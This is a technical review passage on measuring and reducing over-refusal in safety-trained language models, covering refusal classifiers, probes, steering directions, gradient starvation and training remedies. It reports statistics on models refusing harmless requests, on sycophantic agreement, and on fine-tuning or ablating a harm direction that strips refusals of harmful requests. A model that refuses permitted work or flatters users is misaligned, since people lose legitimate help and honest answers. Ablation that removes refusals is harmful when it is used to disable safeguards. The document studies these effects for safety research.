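Many studies count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase like "I cannot". On XSTest replies, this method agreed with human labels 90.0% of the time in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared with 96.3% for WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect refusals. It did much worse in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), where it missed 41 of the 94 refusals in a sample of 200 replies from 32 models, mostly because the models had declined indirectly.

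The error can be even larger in training data. Glass and Miron (2026), in *CompOrca*, tested detection methods on examples from a collection of 4.2 million instructions and replies. Two phrase lists found 4.1% and 5.4% of the replies that people had labelled as noncompliant, while WildGuard found 94.1%. This is partly an unfair test of the phrase lists, because the label also covers replies to questions that can't be answered from the text provided.

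The effect of missed refusals on the four-cell comparison depends on which cells they fall in. If a phrase list misses 44% of refusals in every cell, the measured effects fall to 32 points for wording and 21 for harm, but their ratio stays the same. Suppose instead that the model refuses dangerous-sounding requests with a stock sentence, but often refuses innocent-sounding ones by giving only a reason. If the list misses half the refusals of innocent-sounding requests and none of the others, the measured effects become 68.5 and 28.5 points, which makes the model seem to rely on wording more than it does.

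Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), human annotators found a substantive answer in 27.2% of 500 replies that the judge had labelled as refusals. Most of the error came from one model that wrote long, hedged replies. A refusal count can also misrepresent safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that a small Llama model complied with more harmful requests as fine-tuning continued, but its replies became less harmful, perhaps because many were incoherent.

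### Probes: what the model represents

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmfulness from the internal activity of safety-trained chat models, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of those models. The fine-tuning data were harmless, but the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the versions.

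At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the reply began, the separation had fallen to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. Fine-tuning had therefore weakened refusal without removing the information that the probes read from the request.

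It is less clear that this information was about harm. Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench and their harmless ones from ordinary instruction datasets. Most of these requests either are harmful and sound dangerous or are harmless and sound innocent, so a probe could separate them by detecting dangerous wording. A better test would apply the probe to harmless requests that sound dangerous and harmful ones that sound innocent.

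Even a perfect probe for harm wouldn't show that the model uses harm in its decisions. Suppose a model represents both wording and harm but computes its refusal score with a weight of a = 4 on wording and b = 0 on harm. Harm then has no effect on the score, but the probe still succeeds because it has its own weights, which the researcher fitted to predict harm.

### Masking: which words affect the reply

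Token masking hides one part of a request at a time. Kim and Kim used it to find the words that affected the start of a reply. They replaced each word's internal representation with a neutral value, and three different neutral values gave nearly identical results.

Liu and colleagues score each word by the absolute change in the log-probability of a fixed refusal when they remove the word, so a word that makes refusal less likely can score as highly as one that makes it more likely. They also keep the model's written reasoning the same, so the score can understate the word's influence if that reasoning has already concluded that the request is harmful.

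Masking also can't show whether a model is responding to wording or harm when a request contains both. Hiding "kill" in the request about the business partner removes both the alarming word and the crime, so even a model with perfect judgement should respond differently. The request about the stuck process is harmless with or without the word, so a large drop in refusals after masking is much better evidence that the model relies on wording.

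### Interventions: what the model uses

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers can change its internal activity and see whether the reply changes. Zhang and colleagues paired 24 alarming words with neutral words of similar length and appended each word to 96 prompts. They recorded the difference in activity for every pair on every prompt and averaged the differences to get a single direction.

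Adding 1.5 times the average difference to the model's activity on unmodified prompts raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, depending on the model. Subtracting the same amount from prompts with an inserted alarming word lowered refusals by 9 to 28 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusals by at most 2 points. These results are strong evidence that the direction affects refusal. But a word such as "bomb" can make a request sound more dangerous and seem more harmful, so the direction could represent either property.

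A model can also use a feature too weakly to produce the right behaviour. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) studied three chat models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with abundant training text, but only 43.9% in languages with little. A harm direction learned from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in most of the low-resource ones.

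Removing this direction from a model's activity eliminated most refusals in the well-resourced languages. In the other languages, harmful requests tended to score lower along it, and increasing the score restored many refusals. The models therefore seem to have represented harm in those languages, but often too weakly to trigger refusal. They still failed to refuse some requests after the increase, so this explanation doesn't cover every failure.

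### A direct test of gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* defines the effect by how the response to one feature changes when another becomes stronger. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model with proxies of different strengths, keep the evidence for the intended feature fixed, and measure how each copy responds to that feature alone.

For refusals, an experimenter could add an artificial phrase to the harmful training requests, repeating it to make it more noticeable but leaving the requests otherwise unchanged. After training, they would compare refusal scores for harmful and harmless requests that all lack the phrase. Changing how often the phrase accompanies harm would be a worse test, because each mismatch between phrase and harm is a conflict example that adds evidence about harm.

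The arithmetic from the refusal example predicts the result. With harm at a strength of 1 and 152 units of training time, its weight b would be:

| Strength of the proxy | Weight on harm after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 |

Hermann and colleagues provide a template for this test in small networks. They held the intended feature's reliability at 90% while varying the shortcut's reliability and relative size. But they measured bias from the network's final decisions, subtracting reliance on one feature from reliance on the other. If the response to the proxy, a, rises from 1 to 4 while the response to harm, b, stays at 2, every conflict example switches to the answer that the proxy favours. A test of starvation therefore needs the scores as well as the decisions.

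A falling response to harm would establish displacement. To show that starvation caused it, the experimenter would also have to record each example's pull and check that it shrinks sooner when the proxy is stronger. If starvation is the cause, holding the pull at its starting value of 0.5 should remove the displacement. In the arithmetic, b would then reach 76 after 152 units, whatever the proxy's strength.

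With a proxy strength of 3, the model would still refuse the request about the stuck process, because the wording weight would grow three times as fast as b. Removing starvation can therefore strengthen the response to harm without reducing over-refusal. An experimenter who measured only over-refusal could wrongly conclude that starvation had no effect.

### What five explanations predict

A model may refuse harmless lookalikes for several reasons, and more than one may apply. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause. Balanced data contain all four kinds of request in equal numbers.

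| Explanation | Stronger proxy | Added conflict examples | Longer training | No proxy in training | Small part retrained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starvation | Response to harm falls | Response to harm grows | Slow growth | Much stronger response to harm | Helps if the model represents harm |
| Data never separate the features | Depends on the model's biases | Large improvement | No reliable improvement | Model learns harm | Helps if the model represents harm |
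| Maximum-margin bias | Response to harm falls | Little help while the model can memorise them | Reliance on the proxy remains | Model learns harm | Helps if the part can't memorise the exceptions |
| Harm represented but unused | A probe can still detect harm | A few may be enough | No clear prediction | Model quickly learns to use harm | Large improvement |
| Reward saturation | Signal fades once every reply earns full reward | Signal returns if only some replies succeed | No improvement | Signal still fades at full reward | No clear prediction |

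Adding conflict examples is the least informative of these tests about the cause, because nearly every explanation predicts some improvement. *Safety for Whom?* added pairs of requests about the same subject, one harmless and one harmful. One might ask for a factual explanation of an event and the other for propaganda about it. False refusals fell sharply in two training setups, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high. The improvement shows that the original data lacked useful examples, but not whether starvation had made the problem worse.

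Longer training is more informative if researchers save copies of the model along the way. Cao and colleagues did this for fine-tuning that weakened refusal. After 25 of 200 steps, the harm signal just before the reply had fallen to half its original strength, while compliance with harmful requests had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. Researchers could test for starvation the same way, by checking whether the training signal for harm fades after the model learns the proxy. Longer training alone may miss a slow recovery, and in the two-moons experiment it didn't produce the curved boundary.

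Training without the proxy is the clearest test of displacement, provided another proxy doesn't replace it. In the reward-model experiments of Lamparth and colleagues, penalising length seems to have shifted training towards confident answers. Removing "kill" from safety data could similarly make a model rely on a rude tone, so researchers would need to test other likely cues too. They would also have to keep the harm equally clear when they remove the wording, because a vague paraphrase of a murder request weakens the evidence of harm along with the proxy.

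Retraining a small part of a model tests whether a useful feature is already there, as last-layer retraining did for image classifiers. Aziz and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model without changing its weights. They fitted a small classifier to the model's internal activity, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each poorly served language, and used it to strengthen or weaken the harm direction. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points. So few examples probably couldn't have taught the concept of harm from scratch, which suggests that the model already had the feature but underused it. The result doesn't explain why the original training left it underused.

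Reward saturation applies only to reinforcement learning. To distinguish it from starvation, researchers could train one copy of the model with the proxy and another without it, then compare them when they earn the same reward. If the training signal has faded equally in both but only the copy trained with the proxy responds weakly to harm, saturation can't be the whole explanation. The training traces from DeShortcut-Align don't include this comparison.

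### The nearest experiments so far

No published study seems to have run the direct test on a language model in safety training. In the closest experiment, Kim and Kim tied the stock refusal sentence to one of five words while keeping the harmful requests the same. Llama complied less often with harmless requests containing the chosen word than it did when the sentence was tied to another word. Compliance also fell in Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, by averages of about 8 to 15 points.

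That experiment changed what a word predicted and measured the model's response to the word, but not whether its response to harm became weaker. The word also predicted how a refusal would begin, not whether the request was harmful, since the model saw refusals of harmful requests both with and without the word.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* varied the strength of a cue more directly, from 10% to 90% of the training data, but didn't study refusals. Some of its conditions also changed the evidence for the intended behaviour. In one mathematics task, for example, the cue was that correct answers lay between 1 and 5, so strengthening it left fewer examples with larger answers. Accuracy could drop because the examples covered a narrower range, even without competition between features.

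Kim and Kim's experiment could become a direct test with a few changes. Researchers would have to vary how strongly the chosen word correlates with harmful requests, and test the model on harmful and harmless requests without that word. They would also have to record the training signal to see whether gradient starvation caused any loss of response to harm.

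## Which changes to training reduce reliance on easy cues?

The most dependable change is to add examples in which the cue gives the wrong answer, because these distinguish the intended feature from the cue. If the data already contain some such examples, changing the loss can help a network make better use of them. But if the cue and the intended feature agree on every training example, no loss can favour the intended feature from the data alone.

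### Penalising large scores

*Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's scores. For an example with margin m, the loss becomes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2) × score².

The score and the margin have the same size, so this loss is lowest when the pull, 1/(1 + eᵐ), equals λm. With λ = 0.1, that happens at a margin of 1.63, and any larger margin raises the loss. The penalty therefore discourages a network from fitting a difficult example by relying more on a feature it has already learned, since that would push the margins on examples it already gets right above this value. The network can avoid this by learning a new feature instead.

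The theory shows why this removes the coupling between features in a linearised network. With weight decay, the final margins satisfy

margin of example i = (1/c) × the sum over examples j of Kᵢⱼ × pull of example j.

The matrix K equals US²Uᵀ, where U lists how much of each feature every example contains and S holds the features' strengths. Two examples that share a strong feature therefore affect each other's margins. A penalty on the scores charges each direction in the weights according to the square of its strength, which adds a factor of S⁻² to the solution. That factor cancels S², and UUᵀ is the identity matrix if the network has enough weights to set each example's score separately. What remains is

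margin of example i = (1/λ) × pull of example i.

With spectral decoupling, every example settles at the same margin, regardless of how strong the features are. In the earlier illustration with two training examples, tripling the strength of feature 1 cut the response to feature 2 from 0.21 to 0.16 under weight decay. Under spectral decoupling with λ = 0.1, the response to feature 2 stays at 0.33.

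The cancellation applies at the end of training, and strong features still grow faster before then. It also doesn't help in the refusal example, where wording and harm always agree. The penalty stops the margin at 1.63, but wording still supplies nine tenths of it, because the penalty changes both weights in the same three-to-one ratio as the loss does. The model still refuses the request about the stuck process, but with 79% confidence instead of 98%.

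In the two-moons experiment, the penalty produced the curved boundary that the usual remedies had not. It also made image classifiers more robust to tiny changes designed to fool them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy on altered images rose from 30.1% to 67.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images stayed at about 93%.

### Digits with misleading colours

In Colored MNIST, a network has to distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, and each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy.

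| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation is designed to find features that are equally reliable in both parts of the training data, so each example must be labelled with the part it came from. Spectral decoupling did about as well without those labels.

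The researchers tested the ordinary and penalised networks on coloured digits, grey digits, coloured images with no digit, and blank grey images. On the coloured images with no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, so both still relied on colour, though the ordinary network was completely confident in its answers and the penalised one was much less so. On coloured digits, the ordinary network scored 23.9% and the penalised one 67.2%, because shape could outweigh colour in the penalised network. The penalty therefore reduced how much colour displaced shape, but it did not stop the network from using colour.

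This is weaker evidence about starvation than it seems, because colour predicts the noisy training labels better than shape does. The best rule for the training data therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, and by Hermann and colleagues' standard, much of the ordinary network's preference for colour isn't bias. The theory also doesn't fully explain the improvement. If every training example had ended with the same positive margin, training accuracy would have been 100%, not 70%.

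The researchers also chose the settings by checking accuracy in the test environment, which a developer usually can't do. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges this and treats the result only as a sign that the penalty gives some control over what a network learns. The penalty worked best when introduced at step 450, about when ordinary overfitting began, so a developer might be able to choose that setting without test data.

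### Hair colour and gender

The hair-colour task in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has correct labels and a natural proxy, gender, since blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Group DRO, which uses labels for gender as well as hair colour, reached 87.8% on the worst group.

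This experiment used a variant of the penalty that draws each score towards a target instead of zero. It had a separate target and penalty strength for each hair colour, and the researchers tuned all four settings for worst-group accuracy. The tuning therefore used group information that the training didn't need. The best target was 2.5 for the rarer hair colour and 0.44 for the other, so some of the gain may come from correcting the imbalance between hair colours and not from reducing reliance on gender.

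The gain also depends on the baseline. Puli and colleagues found that ordinary training reached 72.8% accuracy on the worst group after they tuned the learning rate and weight decay, and that spectral decoupling raised this to 81.4%.

### Giving every example the same margin

Puli and colleagues argue that the spectral decoupling penalty works because it encourages equal margins, an explanation that doesn't depend on gradient starvation. They call losses that encourage equal margins "margin control". The penalty also works in their linear task, which the theorem in *Gradient Starvation* doesn't cover.

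Their Theorem 2 shows why equal margins favour a perfect feature. In the task with 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, a weight on the perfect input adds the same amount to every margin. A weight w on the shortcut adds 10w to about 900 margins and subtracts 10w from the other 100 or so. To make the margins equal again, the noise inputs would have to add exactly 20w to each of those 100 or so margins and nothing to the rest. With more examples than inputs, this is almost certainly impossible unless w is zero, so the only solution with equal margins uses the perfect input alone.

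A large language model can fit each example separately, so many solutions may have equal margins, including some that combine the shortcut with memorised noise. The argument also requires training examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because a shortcut that was always right would give equal margins too.

The paper tests four losses:

- **Spectral decoupling** adds a penalty proportional to the square of the score.
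- **Marg-log** adds a penalty that grows more slowly, with the logarithm of the squared score.
- **σ-damp** shrinks large margins before calculating the loss, so the loss starts to rise again once the margin passes a certain point.
- **σ-stitch** uses the ordinary loss up to a threshold, then reverses it.

The researchers compared these with Just Train Twice, which trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. The table shows worst-group accuracy for two of the four losses. In each cell, the first figure comes from tuning with group labels and the second from tuning without them.

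| Training method | Hair colour (CelebA) | Waterbirds | Toxic comments (CivilComments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

All four losses beat ordinary training on every task, with or without group labels for tuning. They also took no longer than ordinary training, whereas Just Train Twice took two to six times as long per pass through the data. Each figure averages only two runs, which is the main weakness of the evidence.

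The toxic-comment result matters most here because it involves language. Kirichenko and colleagues reached about the same accuracy on that task (70.1%) by retraining only BERT's last layer on balanced data. Doing the same with an image network gave a much higher accuracy on Waterbirds (92.9%). The experiments differ in detail, but an output penalty doesn't seem to make balanced data unnecessary.

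### Giving more weight to the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes how much each group of examples counts in training. When the task is to classify hair colour, the groups are blond men, blond women, dark-haired men and dark-haired women. After each step, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(η × loss), using that group's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

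*Not Safe for All* (2026) uses this rule with η = 0.01 to train safety filters for image generators, with groups based on dialect. At that setting, if one group's loss stays 2 higher than another's for 100 steps, its weight relative to the other group grows by a factor of 7.4. The program also draws equally from each group, so that the rarer dialects appear in every batch.

Group DRO can counteract starvation because it gives more weight to the examples that the proxy gets wrong. But if a large model memorises those examples, their loss falls to nearly zero and the extra weight has little effect. Puli and colleagues note that reweighting examples leads a linear model to the same maximum-margin solution as ordinary training. Group DRO therefore also needs a way to prevent memorisation, such as early stopping or strong regularisation.

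It also needs a label for the proxy on every training example. Someone must record each person's gender for the hair colour task, or decide whether each request sounds dangerous for refusals. Ye and colleagues point out that such labels are often hard to get for preference data. If nobody has collected requests like the one about the stuck process, that group is empty and has no loss to reweight.

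*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proposes a training method that doesn't need group labels. The method gives less weight to examples whose gradients conflict with those from a validation set, or are concentrated on the final answer rather than the reasoning. The developer still has to supply evidence about the intended behaviour, in the form of a validation set that rewards good reasoning.

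### When the data contain no evidence

*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) tries to repair a model after fine-tuning by dropping the weaker components of the changes fine-tuning made to its weights. On the toxic-comment task, this cut the measured effect of the shortcut to about 30% of its original size, while accuracy stayed at about 81%.

The researchers then built a set of film reviews in which an artificial marker was the only signal that fine-tuning could learn. The model scored 51% on balanced test data. The repair had nothing to preserve because the whole update encoded the shortcut.

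Giving unreliable examples less weight has a similar limit. Liu and colleagues' DynaCF reduces the weight of preference pairs when surface edits change the reward model's judgement. It raised the smaller model's accuracy on the safety part of RM-Bench from 80.5% to 88.7%, and the larger one's from 90.2% to 91.3%. This works if other pairs contain better evidence about quality. If every pair contained the same cue, the method would reduce all their weights without adding better evidence.

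### Adding examples that separate the features

Conflict examples directly supply the missing evidence. They reduced over-refusal in DeShortcut-Align and in experiments by Xue and colleagues, who matched harmless requests to harmful ones.

The training examples should cover both ways the proxy can fail. Training a model only to disagree with users who are wrong could teach it to disagree with everyone. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) avoids this by pairing each trivia question with one user who believes the right answer and one who believes a wrong answer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that a model trained only to resist pressure can become worse at revising its answer when it should.

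Safety data can easily become one-sided too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) builds preference pairs from harmless prompts by pairing a helpful answer with an unnecessary refusal. Most harmful prompts produced no pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them. Such data can teach a model to answer the question about the stuck process, but it provides little training on how to handle the request to get a grandmother's house.

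Consistency training pairs each prompt with a copy that contains an irrelevant addition, such as the user's own opinion, and trains the model to answer the copy as it would answer the original. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the current model writes the target answers, so no new human answers are needed. The developer still has to know which additions should make no difference, and if the model's answer to the original prompt is wrong, training teaches it to repeat the mistake.

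### Training on ties

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding ties to preference data. Ties are pairs of equally good replies that differ in the proxy. The training program picks the winner of each tie at random, so the proxy can't predict it.

In the earlier bread dough example, the reward model had a weight of 2 on length and 1 on quality after ordinary training. If two equally good replies differ in length by 2, the model gives the longer one a lead of 4. A random label favouring the longer reply then pulls towards length with a strength of only 0.018, while one favouring the shorter reply pulls away from length with a strength of 0.982. On average, training on the tie pushes against length with a strength of 0.48 and does not change the quality weight.

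This also restores the signal for quality, because length no longer gives the ordinary pairs a wide lead. If we train from the start with one tie for every ordinary pair, the quality weight reaches about 4.9 after 152 units of time, compared with 1.3 without ties, and the length weight falls nearly to zero. The model then prefers a better but shorter reply with 99% probability, up from 5%. Ties therefore address both starvation and missing evidence in this example.

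Moya and colleagues analyse DPO with a simple linear model and small margins, and show that reliance on a proxy can come from the proxy being more common in chosen replies or from its correlation with features that matter. Collecting more data of the same kind removes neither source. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that ties reduce the reliance that comes from the ordinary pairs but don't eliminate it.

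Ties also have to be truly equal in quality. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*, a reader asked what happens if developers can judge only how good a reply looks after careful inspection. The answer was that ties can reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance, but can't make the model better than the developers' careful judgement, so a bias that survives careful inspection would remain.

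Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in safety training in *Selective Tie Learning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and inserted emojis so that the safe reply usually had more than the unsafe one in training and fewer in testing. They made ties by pairing a safe reply with a copy that had no emojis.

With 500 randomly chosen ties, the model preferred the safe reply in 59.3% of test pairs. With the 500 ties on which it had the strongest unjustified preference, the figure was 68.4%. Selecting ties this way requires an initial round of training but no further labels. The test used an artificial cue in the replies, so it doesn't show that ties would stop a model from reacting to alarming words in a request.

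### Varying the replies

Developers can also weaken a proxy by changing how they produce replies. If one language model writes every chosen reply and another writes every rejected one, their styles can reveal which reply was chosen. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that this problem grows the more the two models' habits differ. If the first model uses headings in 90% of its replies and the second in 10%, headings alone identify the chosen reply 90% of the time. Under Qiu and colleagues' formula, a model that had learned this cue would get only 36% of the normal signal about quality.

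If each model supplied half of the chosen replies and half of the rejected ones, headings would predict the choice no better than chance. Nobody would need to list the models' habits, which helps because some are hard to see. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the models that write preference data can pass on sycophancy even when the data look neutral. It suggests taking both replies in each pair from models with similar levels of sycophancy.

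In Kim and Kim's experiments, training on refusals that gave only reasons reduced over-refusal more than varying the stock refusal sentence did. However, neither change adds training requests that sound harmful but are harmless, or the reverse.

### Comparing the remedies

| Change | Knowledge of the proxy | Main cost | Starvation | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output penalties and margin control | None for training, but group labels help with tuning | Tuning, and sometimes lower average accuracy | Reduces it in linearised theory | No |
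| Group DRO | A label for every training example | Labelling, and sometimes lower average accuracy | Reduces it until the model memorises the rare groups | No |
| Conflict examples | Which cue to separate, and the correct answer | Writing and checking examples | Keeps a training signal for the intended feature | Yes |
| Ties | How to change the cue without changing quality | Building reliable pairs | Restores the signal for quality | Yes |
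| Varied replies | Which choices about producing the data could create cues | More sources of replies | Makes cues in the replies less predictive | Only for cues in the replies |

Remedies that require the developer to name a proxy can also replace it with another, as the length penalty seemed to do by favouring confident answers. Inoculation prompting changes the instructions during training instead of the loss or the replies, but it too requires the developer to describe the unwanted trait. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* found no training method that was consistently more robust, so switching methods isn't a substitute for these remedies.

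### What researchers have tested on language models

Conflict examples and changes to the wording of refusals have the best support in safety training, because researchers have measured their effects on both harmful and harmless requests. Ties have support from controlled preference tasks. Spectral decoupling and the other margin-control losses are plausible options for safety fine-tuning and preference training, but there seem to be no published tests of them in either setting.

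The nearest equivalent in preference training is identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains that IPO uses squared error to draw every pair towards the same lead. This resembles margin control, but IPO is meant to prevent overfitting. In the bread example, the lead would stop at the target, but length would still supply four fifths of it.

Some other preference losses also have a "target margin" but have nearly the opposite effect. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) subtracts the target from the lead before calculating the loss. With a target of 2, a pair with a lead of 2 has a pull of 0.5, compared with 0.12 without a target. The training signal lasts longer, but the loss doesn't stop the lead from growing or make it equal across pairs.

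Researchers have tested more general forms of robust optimisation on language models. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) applied them to reward modelling, reinforcement learning and DPO in models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, and improved results on unfamiliar datasets. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) applied a related method to spans of text and tested it on mathematics and coding. Better results on unfamiliar data don't establish that a model relies less on a particular proxy.

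*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) studies group balancing and also measures refusals. It fine-tunes a chat model on 2,000 maths problems, then checks the model's replies to 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. This measures whether maths training erodes refusals. It doesn't test whether balancing makes refusals depend more on a prompt's harmfulness and less on its wording.

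Researchers could test an output penalty directly by fine-tuning copies of a model with and without it, using different numbers of the matched examples from Xue and colleagues. If the penalty helps the model learn from scarce evidence, the model should need fewer matched examples to reach a given level of over-refusal, without complying with more harmful requests. Based on the refusal arithmetic, the penalty would mostly make the model less confident if there were no matched examples.
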